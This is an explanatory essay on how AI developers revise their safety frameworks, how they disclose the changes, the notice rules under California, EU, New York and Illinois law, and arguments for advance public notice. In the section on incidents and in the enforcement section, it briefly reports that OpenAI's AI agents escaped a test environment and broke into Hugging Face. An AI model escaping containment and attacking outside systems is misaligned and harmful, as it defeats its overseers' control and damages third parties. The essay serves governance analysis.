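# Telling regulators, rivals and the public when an AI developer changes its safety policy

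## Safety frameworks, their revisions and the people who rely on them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with making a biological weapon, and what it will do if a test finds one. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Companies began writing these documents voluntarily in 2023, and lawmakers have since built on them. Developers revise them, sometimes several times a year, and a revision can strengthen or weaken a promise that other people were relying on. Regulators, companies and outside critics disagree about whom a developer should tell about such a change, how soon and in how much detail, and what it may keep confidential.

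### What a framework contains

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) divides a good framework into four parts. The developer identifies risks, decides how much risk it will accept and how to measure it, lists the steps that will keep risk below that level, and assigns responsibility for the decisions. An if-then rule connects these parts. If a model's measured capability reaches a threshold, safeguards of matching strength must be in place. If the developer cannot manage that, it should pause development or deployment until it can.

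OpenAI's rule on cyberattacks is a good example because a model has now triggered it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards before release, while one at Critical needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI means to release it. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model with the right tools can discover unknown flaws in well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at that level for the first time in *Path to Astra*. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, OpenAI made it harder for Astra to comply with harmful cyber requests, committed to monitoring the model for signs of breaking through its safeguards, and planned to give a limited group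 access first. An OpenAI vice president conceded that the measures would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

All of this depended on the definition of one threshold, Critical. If OpenAI had first redefined it so that Astra fell short, the extra measures would have become optional. Small differences in wording matter for the same reason. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set a threshold at AI that could compress two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic (2026) chose the first reading five weeks later, in version 3.1.

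Real frameworks are looser than the if-then scheme suggests. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, surveyed the frameworks of twelve developers and found capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. The commitments in these documents can be as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best score was 34% and the median was 18%. They criticized the use of phrases like "may consider" for decisions as major as a pause.

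### From one document to twelve

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September of that year. In that first version, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which it labelled a "living document", so revisions were expected. Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024.

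The same month, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish such documents, and METR counts four more that joined later. Twelve of these companies have published one, seven of them for the first time within the same two weeks in February 2025. According to GovAI, the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, which let regulators hold companies to frameworks that had been voluntary.

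### How often the documents change

*Silent Revision*, by the Oxford researcher Zhu (2026), has the fullest record of framework versions. Zhu collected every public framework text from the twelve developers.

| Developer | First version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | 2.0 (15 October 2024); 2.1 (31 March 2025); 2.2 (14 May 2025); 3.0 (24 February 2026); 3.1 (2 April 2026); 3.2 (29 April 2026); 3.3 (26 May 2026); 3.4 (8 July 2026) |
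| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 (beta) | 2 (15 April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 2.0 (4 February 2025); 3.0 (22 September 2025); 3.1 (17 April 2026) |
| Naver | 17 June 2024 | 2.0 (7 July 2026) |
| Magic | 2 July 2024 | – |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | 2 (7 April 2026) |
| G42 | 6 February 2025 | – |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | February 2026 |
| Amazon | 9 February 2025 | – |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 (draft) | 20 February 2025 (draft); 20 August 2025; 30 December 2025; 30 June 2026 |
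| Cohere | 11 February 2025 | – |
| NVIDIA | 17 February 2025 | – |

That makes nineteen revisions: one in 2024, eight in 2025 and ten between January and early July 2026. Anthropic accounts for much of the recent pace, having gone from version 3.0 to 3.4 in 134 days, or about one revision every five weeks. OpenAI took sixteen months to produce its only numbered revision, and five developers have never revised theirs.

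The table leaves out some changes because developers also replace files without changing the version label. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most corrected typography or a link, but one of Meta's, in March 2025, contained material changes, meaning changes to a commitment's scope, trigger, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence. Meta deleted a few words from the statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered models that match the frontier without exceeding it. Both files were labelled "version 1.1", so people who downloaded the framework a few weeks apart could have received different commitments.

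Some developers now also publish a compliance document, a separate framework written to satisfy a law, alongside their voluntary one. Anthropic's dates from December 2025 and OpenAI's from 28 May 2026. When OpenAI (2026) announced its compliance document, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. One decision can therefore lead to two revisions on different dates. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research in the voluntary policy on 8 July 2026 and updated the compliance document to match on 24 July.

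Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appeared to have released a newer numbered version of its voluntary framework by early December 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was still at version 3.4, but the company kept editing its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a companion document that lists goals for its safety work. On 6 October it completed a goal on testing its own safeguards, and on 19 October it removed that goal from the list, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. OpenAI's position is less clear. On 18 August it disclosed that it was rewriting its framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Three months later, OpenAI's blog post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new processes, including a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next, but the numbered framework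 was still the one from April 2025.

### Regulators, rivals and the public

To check compliance, a regulator needs the complete, dated text of every version and a way to see which duties changed. The dates matter because a company that revises its framework every five weeks could breach one version and comply with the next. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A regulator may also need material that the developer has cut from the public copy.

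For a rival deciding on its own safeguards, a plain statement of what the developer will now require of itself is more useful than the developer's reasons. Some frameworks contain conditional clauses, which are commitments that a developer may relax, or that apply differently, depending on what its rivals do. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. In Anthropic's version 3.0, the promise to delay development lasts only while the company believes it has a significant lead. Where such clauses exist, a change at one company can alter what another is required to do under its own policy, provided the second company hears of it.

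The public is a loose group of users, employees, investors and researchers, who all have to decide whom to trust but approach that decision differently.

- Employees may have to judge whether their company has broken its policy. Anthropic has a procedure for reporting suspected violations, which it revised to match version 3.0. Anthropic released that revision to staff in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March.
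- Investors and business customers want to know what risks they are taking on. The question became less abstract for Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, when it filed for a public share offering.
- Researchers score and compare frameworks, and a score goes stale when the text changes. By July 2026 half of the twelve documents that METR had surveyed the previous December had newer versions.

Revisions to safety frameworks come up in public arguments about trust. In October 2026 the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduced a list of nine grievances that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin had put to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Two concerned framework documents. Calvin objected that version 3.0 gave up the unilateral commitment to slow or stop, and that the compliance document was weaker than the policy it supplements. Amodei answered at length. Calvin is only one critic,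 though a well-informed one, and most users will never open a safety framework. They depend on people like him, and on journalists and researchers, to read it for them, so it matters whether those readers can tell what changed.

### The forms and moments of notice

A revision account is a developer's published statement of what changed between two versions. Zhu sorts the nineteen revisions by the form of this account.

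Five revisions, all Anthropic's, came with a redline, which is a copy of the document with every insertion and deletion marked. The redline for version 3.1 has fifteen marked passages. Six are editorial, and readers have to work out for themselves which of the other nine matter.

Six revisions came with an itemised list of changes. Meta's change log for version 2 of its framework, for example, shows that the measure for models at its "high" risk threshold changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", which readers can understand without any other document.

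For four revisions, the developer described the changes in a narrative, usually a blog post. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, a complete rewrite, it published an essay on "some of the thinking behind the changes" but did not publish a redline.

The remaining four, all from xAI, came with no account of the changes. In its June 2026 revision, xAI replaced a numerical limit on how often a model could give dishonest answers on the MASK benchmark with a general description of acceptable risk, and the company published nothing that pointed this out.

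Timing is a separate matter from form, since a perfect redline can arrive a month late. There are four possible moments.

Companies commonly give advance notice of changes to the rules they set for their customers. For example, Anthropic announced a new usage policy in October 2026 that took effect on 12 November, as described in Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. Comparable cases are hard to find for safety frameworks. The closest is OpenAI's announcement in August that it was rewriting its framework, but that announcement included no new text for readers to examine.

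Developers that explain a change to their safety policy usually give notice on the day of the change. Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy and the accompanying essay on 24 February 2026, the date the policy took effect, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the same date as the document it introduces.

Lawmakers require developers to give notice within a fixed period after changing a safety policy. Developers have thirty days to publish the change under California's rules and five business days to inform the AI Office under the EU's.

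Last, a company may explain a change only when someone asks, or never. Meta's replaced file and xAI's revisions are examples. Anyone who wants to know what changed has to ask the company or compare saved copies line by line. Zhu points to The Midas Project, a nonprofit that routinely makes such comparisons and logs edits to AI companies' policies, including edits the companies did not announce.

### Policy changes, incidents and system cards

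Notice of a policy change is easy to confuse with an incident report or a system card. An incident report describes something that went wrong. A system card accompanies a new model and gives its test results and the safeguards around it at release. Neither shows whether the developer's policy has changed, since a developer can report an incident under an unchanged policy or revise the policy when it has no incident to report and no model to release.

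OpenAI made nearly every kind of safety announcement within four weeks of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that, after testing, the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treated that finding separately from a July incident in which the company's AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. News that OpenAI was rewriting its framework came out the same day, and was the only one of these announcements about a change of policy.

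On paper, the companies also separate policy changes from incident reports and model reports. The contents page of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document, has separate headings for critical safety incidents, model reporting and "framework change management". In practice, the companies mix these disclosures. Anthropic's policy page lists new versions of the policy alongside announcements about risk assessments of particular models, and its *Risk Report* (2026), which runs to well over seventy pages, has a short section near the front on changes to the policy since the previous report. One of those changes concerns what the company may redact.

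## What the law requires, and by what date

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish any material change to their safety frameworks within 30 days. Similar rules take effect in New York on 1 January 2027 and in Illinois on 1 January 2028. Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice report their changes to a regulator instead, and may never have to publish the full text.

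### California

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as it stood on 1 January 2026, a "large frontier developer" must write, publish and comply with a framework. The section is part of the law known as SB 53. If the developer makes a "material modification" to the framework, it must publish the modified version and a justification within 30 days. It must also review the framework at least once a year, though the review need not lead to any change.

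The developer must publish this notice on its website. The section does not require the developer to write to the attorney general, who enforces the law, so the attorney general's office learns of a revision the same way the public does. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the law's heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company just above that threshold, the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

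Two other duties in the same section matter when a company changes its framework shortly before releasing a model. By the day of release, the developer must publish a transparency report. A large developer's report must summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements. A large developer also must not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with the framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

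California puts few limits on what a revised framework may contain. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, from capability thresholds to the risks of using its own models internally, but the developer chooses the approach and the criteria that trigger an update. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called this a low floor in Fortune (2026). In his summary, a company adopts whatever safety plan it likes and communicates honestly about it, "changing it as needed".

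### The European Union

Developers can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice as a way of meeting their obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

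A signatory that updates its framework must include a changelog describing how and why the framework has changed, with a version number and a date. It must then give the AI Office unredacted access to the update within five business days of the update being "confirmed". The duty applies to every update, so the developer does not have to decide whether a change is material. But the developer describes in its own framework how it determines that an update is confirmed, so it could draft a change and discuss it for months before it had to give the AI Office anything.

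The Code also restricts what a revision can say. Updates must keep the framework at least "state-of-the-art", so a developer that weakens a test may have to justify the new text as well as submit it. The developer must reassess the framework every twelve months, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that its models' risks are no longer acceptable. The assessment must cover any times the developer did not follow its framework, and why.

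The public gets much less information. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories should publish high-level summaries of their frameworks when needed to reduce risks. Those summaries may not mention that a particular test has become optional.

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code itself sets no fines. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the AI Office's enforcement powers start in 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones.

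### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act close to California's SB 53. The revision duty, the duty to report on release day and the ban on misleading statements in New York State's *Transparency requirements* (2026) match California's almost word for word.

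California requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" the ten subjects, while New York requires one that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. The difference could matter because if a published framework describes more of a company's practices, more changes to those practices will also change the framework and require notice.

The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to carry out the act. The office may adopt rules, and under the bill it can consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. If it did, New York would require both public notice, as California does, and direct notice, as the EU does. Either way, developers must file a disclosure statement with the office and renew it after a "material change", but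 the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, so weakening a safety test would not trigger a renewal.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, as reported in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start of the duties on frameworks and audits. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same 30-day rule. Unlike the California and New York laws, it also requires the developer to hire an independent auditor every year to report whether it has substantially complied with the section on frameworks, which includes the 30-day rule. The auditor must describe and explain any material deviations, and the developer must publish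 a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. In the other two states, a late notice may go unpunished unless a critic or an official spots it.

| | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the duty | 1 January 2026 | On signing; enforceable from 2026 for new models | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
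| Who is covered | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same as New York |
| What starts the clock | A material modification | Confirmation of any update | A material modification | A material modification |
| Who is told | The public | The AI Office | The public | The public |
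| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Content of the notice | Modified framework and justification | Unredacted framework with changelog, version number and date | Modified framework and justification | Modified framework and justification |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
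| Who enforces it | Attorney general | European Commission, through the AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three state laws together as a de facto national standard, since developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states. The standard for notice of revisions is California's, because the other two legislatures copied its rule.

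### A worked example

Suppose a developer's framework says that outside experts must test whether each new model could help someone make or use biological weapons. On Monday 1 June 2026, the developer changes "must" to "may" in that requirement. On Wednesday 10 June, it releases a model that no outside expert has tested. The developer is large enough for SB 53 to apply and has signed the EU Code. The duties imposed by New York and Illinois have not begun.

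| Date | Due in California | Due in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 June | Nothing; the 30 days begin | Nothing; the five business days begin if the developer confirms the update today |
| Monday 8 June | Nothing | Updated framework and changelog to the AI Office |
| Wednesday 10 June | Transparency report on the new model | Model Report to the AI Office |
| Wednesday 1 July | Modified framework and justification | Last day for a Model Report if the developer qualifies for a delay |

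In California, the developer must state in its release-day report the extent to which outside evaluators took part in its assessments, so it has to disclose that they did not. Anyone who has read the old framework, which may still be on the company's website, can see that the release does not match it. But the developer does not have to publish the new text or justify the change until 1 July, three weeks after people have started using the model.

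The ban on misleading statements limits what the developer can claim in those three weeks. Suppose its report includes a sentence such as "we assessed this model in accordance with our framework". That is true of the new framework but false of the old one, which is the only version anyone outside the company can read. The attorney general could argue that the sentence is misleading, and the developer would then have to show that it spoke in good faith and that the statement was reasonable. The developer can avoid the problem by publishing the new framework by 10 June, as companies that explain their revisions usually do. It can also avoid it by making no general claim about compliance, and can then still keep quiet about the change until July.

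The example is also favourable, because SB 53 requires a specific disclosure about outside evaluators. If the developer had dropped one of its own internal tests, it could accurately summarise the tests it did run, and readers might never realise that it had dropped one. If it had used the model only internally, it would not have to publish a transparency report. It would only have to include any assessment of the risks from that use in its regular summary to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally due every three months.

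The AI Office would get more information, and get it sooner. By 8 June it should have the new framework and a changelog, two days before the release and more than three weeks before the public in California must have them. The Model Report is due when the developer places the model on the European market. It must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and, if no independent evaluator took part, justify that. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, in this case by 1 July, but it must send an interim version with its main justification without delay.

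Another rule in the Code might delay the release. Signatories must have confirmed their framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market. The rule appears in the part of the Code on creating a framework, and it is unclear whether it also covers later updates. If it does, the developer could not release the model under the relaxed requirement until 15 June, when the AI Office would have had the new text for a week. This is the closest any of the four sets of rules comes to requiring advance notice, and only the regulator would receive it.

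### What the texts leave open

California's legislature used the phrase "material modification" without defining it, as Zhu points out. New York's and Illinois's lists of definitions do not include it either. Zhu's definition applies to individual commitments, so changing "must" to "may" is plainly material under it. But the statute refers to a modification of the framework as a whole. A developer could argue that softening one requirement in a long document does not materially modify it, so the 30 days never start. The company makes this judgement by itself, and people who have not heard of the change cannot dispute it.

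Even when a developer accepts that its revision is material, neither California nor the EU requires it to identify each commitment it changed. Zhu points this out and proposes adding such a requirement. Under SB 53, a company that rewrites its whole framework could publish the new text with a few paragraphs about its reasons. The European changelog improves on this because it must describe how the framework changed as well as why, but the Code does not specify how much detail to give. An entry reading "revised the section on external testing" might be enough.

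Readers could fill this gap by comparing the old and new texts, if they can get both. SB 53 requires the developer to publish the modified framework but not to keep the old one online. Anthropic's compliance document repeats the 30-day duty as the company's own commitment. Zhu found that the document's changelog describes four versions, but that Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts from the site that hosts them, so readers cannot check the changes Anthropic describes.

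SB 53 also doesn't make clear which version binds the developer in the meantime. It requires a company to comply with its framework, and in the example two frameworks exist between 1 June and 1 July. If the published text binds until the company replaces it, the release on 10 June was a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. If the new text binds as soon as the company adopts it, the developer complied with a rule that nobody outside the company could read. The statute's wording supports either reading, but the first seems closer to the purpose of a transparency law. Under the second, a developer accused of breaking its framework could answer that it had changed the framework a week earlier and still had three weeks to announce it.

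Regulators could settle some of these questions through guidance. New York's new office can make rules, and the chairs who drafted the EU chapter asked the AI Office to keep advising developers on how to comply. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, treats the implementation of SB 53 as a series of choices for California, with consequences for AI governance well beyond the state.

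### Enforcement up to December 2026

Public accusations under SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The group argued that even if the relevant rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. This argument concerns the timing of revisions as much as safeguards, because outsiders cannot tell whether a release broke a company's framework if the company clarifies it only afterward. A representative of the attorney general told Fortune that the department was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

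*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a second allegation, which the Midas Project made in September. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including of the danger of losing control of a model, but the group said it had not done so for Astra. Neither complaint accuses OpenAI of missing the 30-day deadline for a revised framework.

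By then the state was investigating OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. At the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta served the company with a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and the department's monitoring of the whole industry's compliance with California law. Bonta had also been building in-house expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

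California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, by testing without adequate safeguards models it knew to be dangerous. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the incident.

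The Associated Press account mentions no claim under SB 53, but it quotes Bonta's allegation that OpenAI's promises about safety and security are deceptive. The alleged conduct resembles what SB 53 forbids, but the remedies could cost far more than $1 million per violation. A developer deciding how to announce a weaker policy may therefore have more to fear from the older law on business practices. The suit offers little guidance on how a court would treat a late revision notice, because OpenAI's alleged wrongdoing concerns how it tested its models.

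In August, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

### Federal proposals and the White House accord

In September 2026, Bonta and a bipartisan coalition of attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers immediately. The year before, President Trump had signed an executive order that aimed to block state laws on AI safety, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. If Congress or the courts set the state laws aside without a federal replacement, the 30-day duty would end too.

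The leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with Trump on 29 September 2026, but it does not appear to require them to tell anyone when they change a safety framework. CBS News describes it as a "statement of principles" that will voluntarily hold the companies to "robust internal controls", and mentions no such duty. Because the accord is voluntary, regulators could not enforce a deadline for notice even if the companies had explicitly promised to give it.

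## The case for public notice before a change takes effect

No AI law in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union requires a developer to warn the public before it weakens its safety framework. California gives developers 30 days after a change to disclose it. The closest provision to a waiting period is in the EU's Code of Practice, and it would let only the regulator see a change early. Some people who follow safety frameworks closely think the public should see a change while there is still time to argue against it.

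### Reliance and objection

People can only rely on a promise if they know it still holds. Suppose a public health official reads that a developer will not release a model until outside experts have tested it for help with biological weapons, so she spends her budget on other threats. If the developer can delete that sentence without telling anyone, it gives her little more assurance than if the developer had never written it. Checking once doesn't help, because the developer could delete it the next day. Zhu sees the same problem for auditors, because an auditor who works only from the current text accepts every unannounced change as the new baseline.

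Even if people should have relied less on the promise, the company's freedom to change it makes notice more important, because those who depend on it need to know when it changes. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy. He added that Anthropic had always warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, though he conceded that readers could easily think the company was binding itself.

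Reliance is only a limited reason for advance notice, because same-day notice would also tell the official that the promise had gone, though she would have less time to adjust. The stronger reason is that objections are most useful while the decision is open. At that stage a critic only has to persuade the developer to edit a draft, whereas after adoption the critic has to persuade it to reverse a decision that its leadership has approved, perhaps after it has released a model under the new rule.

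Anthropic's recent revisions suggest that outside readers find real problems. Readers of version 3.0 noticed that the threshold for automated AI research was ambiguous, and that there was some doubt about whether the company could still pause development in situations the policy did not mention. Anthropic clarified both points in version 3.1. In July, it revised the threshold again because further discussion had raised a case that the second wording did not settle, in which AI tools speed up research but other factors slow it down, so overall progress stays constant. Anthropic decided that a model would not cross the threshold in that case.

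The company used three wordings of one threshold in less than five months. If it had invited public comment for a month before version 3.0, readers would probably have caught the first problem, which they found within five weeks. They might not have caught the second, which took longer to find.

Forum commenters have suggested that each framework should specify a period for public comment before a change takes effect, and that even a short one would help. They accept that a developer may learn something just before a release that justifies a weaker rule. But they think weakening a rule just as it is about to apply should count against a developer unless it explains the change well. Outsiders find it hard to tell an honest reassessment from a convenient one, and a comment period would at least give them time to examine the reasons.

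### Monitoring changes and listing them

Without advance notice, the public depends on monitors such as The Midas Project, whose public log, the Watchtower, records changes to safety policies and violations of them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the group, Gallagher identifies three gaps in current law: minimum standards for frameworks are weak, no independent party checks whether companies follow them, and nothing stops a company from weakening a commitment when it becomes inconvenient.

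Advance notice would help a little with the last gap. Gallagher instead wants independent bodies to write the standards, much as the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the accounting rules that American companies follow. The company that gains from a release now also decides what counts as safe enough, and a month's warning would not change that. Her example still offers some support for advance notice, because the board publishes draft standards and invites comments before adopting them.

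Monitoring has practical limits too. A monitor can only compare files that somebody has saved. Zhu had to get fourteen of the files for the historical record from the Internet Archive, and could not get the three editions of Anthropic's compliance document that the company had withdrawn. Even with both files, a monitor has to work out which edits matter, usually without the company's help.

Zhu would give that work to the developer, which would have to list each material change to a commitment and say whether the change strengthens or weakens it, in a form readers can check against the text. Zhu does not ask for this list before the change takes effect, but it would be especially useful then, because readers with a few weeks to comment on a long draft need to know where to look.

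Zhu's argument that a redline automatically satisfies this duty is hard to reconcile with the requirement to state a direction. The redline for version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy marked all five material changes that Zhu identified, but nothing the company published gave the direction of two of them. The duty would work better if the developer had to publish both a redline and a list.

Stating the direction of a change is less subjective than it may sound. Zhu's coding rules rank the verbs in a commitment, with "must" and "will" at the top, then "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "consider", and "recommend" at the bottom. A plain statement of practice, such as "we test every model", ranks with "must". A commitment becomes weaker if it moves down this scale, covers fewer cases, applies only at a higher threshold or no longer involves an outside party. Deleting an item from a list that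 begins with "including" counts as a change, but deleting one from a list of examples does not.

### What developers promise about their own revisions

Anthropic used to promise advance notice of changes to its safety policy, but it no longer does. In version 2.2, from May 2025, it said it would update the public text before any change took effect. In version 3.0, it promised only to publish the new text on or before the date it takes effect, and the wording is the same in version 3.4.

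The old wording required some gap between publishing a change and adopting it, but an hour would have been enough, so the practical difference may be small. The old wording was still in force when Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day it took effect, so the company kept its promise only if it published first. The changelog in version 3.0 does not mention the looser wording.

Anthropic could publish proposed changes to its policy and ask for comments before adopting them, because its procedure already has separate steps for proposing and approving them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board then approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic also says it will try not to make a goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap less ambitious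 simply because it cannot meet it. This limits the reasons for changing a goal but does not require the company to give notice beforehand.

Microsoft used to commit to discussing improvements to its framework every six months. Since February 2026, it has committed to doing so at least every twelve months. In its change log, Microsoft describes this as "adjusting the update cadence" and doesn't mention that the reviews became less frequent.

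### Making only weakenings wait

The main objection to advance notice is that it would delay urgent improvements. A developer that finds a flaw in its safeguards should fix it the same day, and a rule that made it wait a month would leave people less safe.

This objection is weaker than it first appears, because a framework sets a minimum and a developer can add safeguards without changing it. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy explicitly says that the company may pause development even when the policy does not require it. A waiting period for changes to the text therefore delays an improvement in practice only if the existing text prevents it.

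Supporters of advance notice can also answer that only changes that weaken a policy need to wait. A stronger commitment would take effect on publication, and a weaker one after a fixed period, say 30 days. In the earlier example, on 1 June the developer changes "must" to "may" in its rule on outside testing, and on 10 June it releases an untested model. With a 30-day wait, the old requirement would bind it until 1 July, so it would have to arrange the outside test or hold the release. Either way, its critics would have a month to respond.

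The rule is harder to apply when a company thinks loosening a commitment will improve safety. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full model assessments from three months to six. It said teams had put frequency ahead of quality under the shorter interval. In July 2026, it stopped giving fully unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead, because some of the information was highly sensitive.

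Both changes weaken a commitment for sensible reasons. Waiting would probably have done little harm in the first case, where the company had recently missed the three-month deadline by only three days. In the second, a delay could matter if the company had reason to fear a leak. An emergency exception would deal with that by letting the developer make the change at once if it published the new text and the reason for the urgency on the same day. The old text would return after 30 days unless the developer confirmed the change.

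A bigger problem is that the developer decides which changes weaken the policy. Anthropic described the changes in version 3.1 as mostly clarifications that did not significantly alter the substance. Zhu counted four weakened commitments and one new one in the same revision. If a notice rule had relied on Anthropic's description, none of the four weakened commitments would have had to wait before taking effect.

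Some changes also strengthen a commitment in one way and weaken it in another. Zhu found 54 of these among the 306 material changes to existing commitments and classed all 54 as weakenings. A waiting rule could also treat mixed changes as weakenings by default. This would delay a few real improvements, but a developer could often avoid the delay by splitting the change and adopting the stronger part immediately.

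Making promises harder to weaken may also discourage developers from making them. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky as saying that Anthropic's old framework created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting otherwise could have forced a costly slowdown. Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But a developer that cannot quickly loosen a rule has a reason to decide that the rule does not apply, and that decision would not appear in a redline. A 30-day wait probably adds little to this pressure, since most of it comes from the rule itself. The wait could have a larger effect on new frameworks, because a developer that expects to wait every time it loosens a "must" has a good reason to write "may" instead.

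### Precedents from other industries

American nuclear regulation has a similar rule. Every nuclear power plant has an emergency plan, which covers staffing, warning the public and protecting people nearby, among other things. Under 10 CFR 50.54(q), the operator may change the plan without approval only if it carries out and keeps an analysis showing that the change does not reduce the plan's effectiveness and that the plan still meets the regulations. It must then report the change to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within 30 days after putting it into effect.

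If the change would reduce the plan's effectiveness, the operator must apply to amend its licence and wait for the commission's approval. The application must identify the change, give the reason for it and explain why the revised plan would still meet the regulations. The commission ordinarily publishes notice of a proposed amendment and allows time for public comment, with exceptions for emergencies.

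This is good evidence that a regulator can treat changes that weaken safeguards differently from other changes. It also suggests a way to handle companies classifying their own changes, since an operator that decides a change is harmless must write down why and keep the record for inspectors. An AI developer could publish a similar analysis whenever it says a revision is only a clarification.

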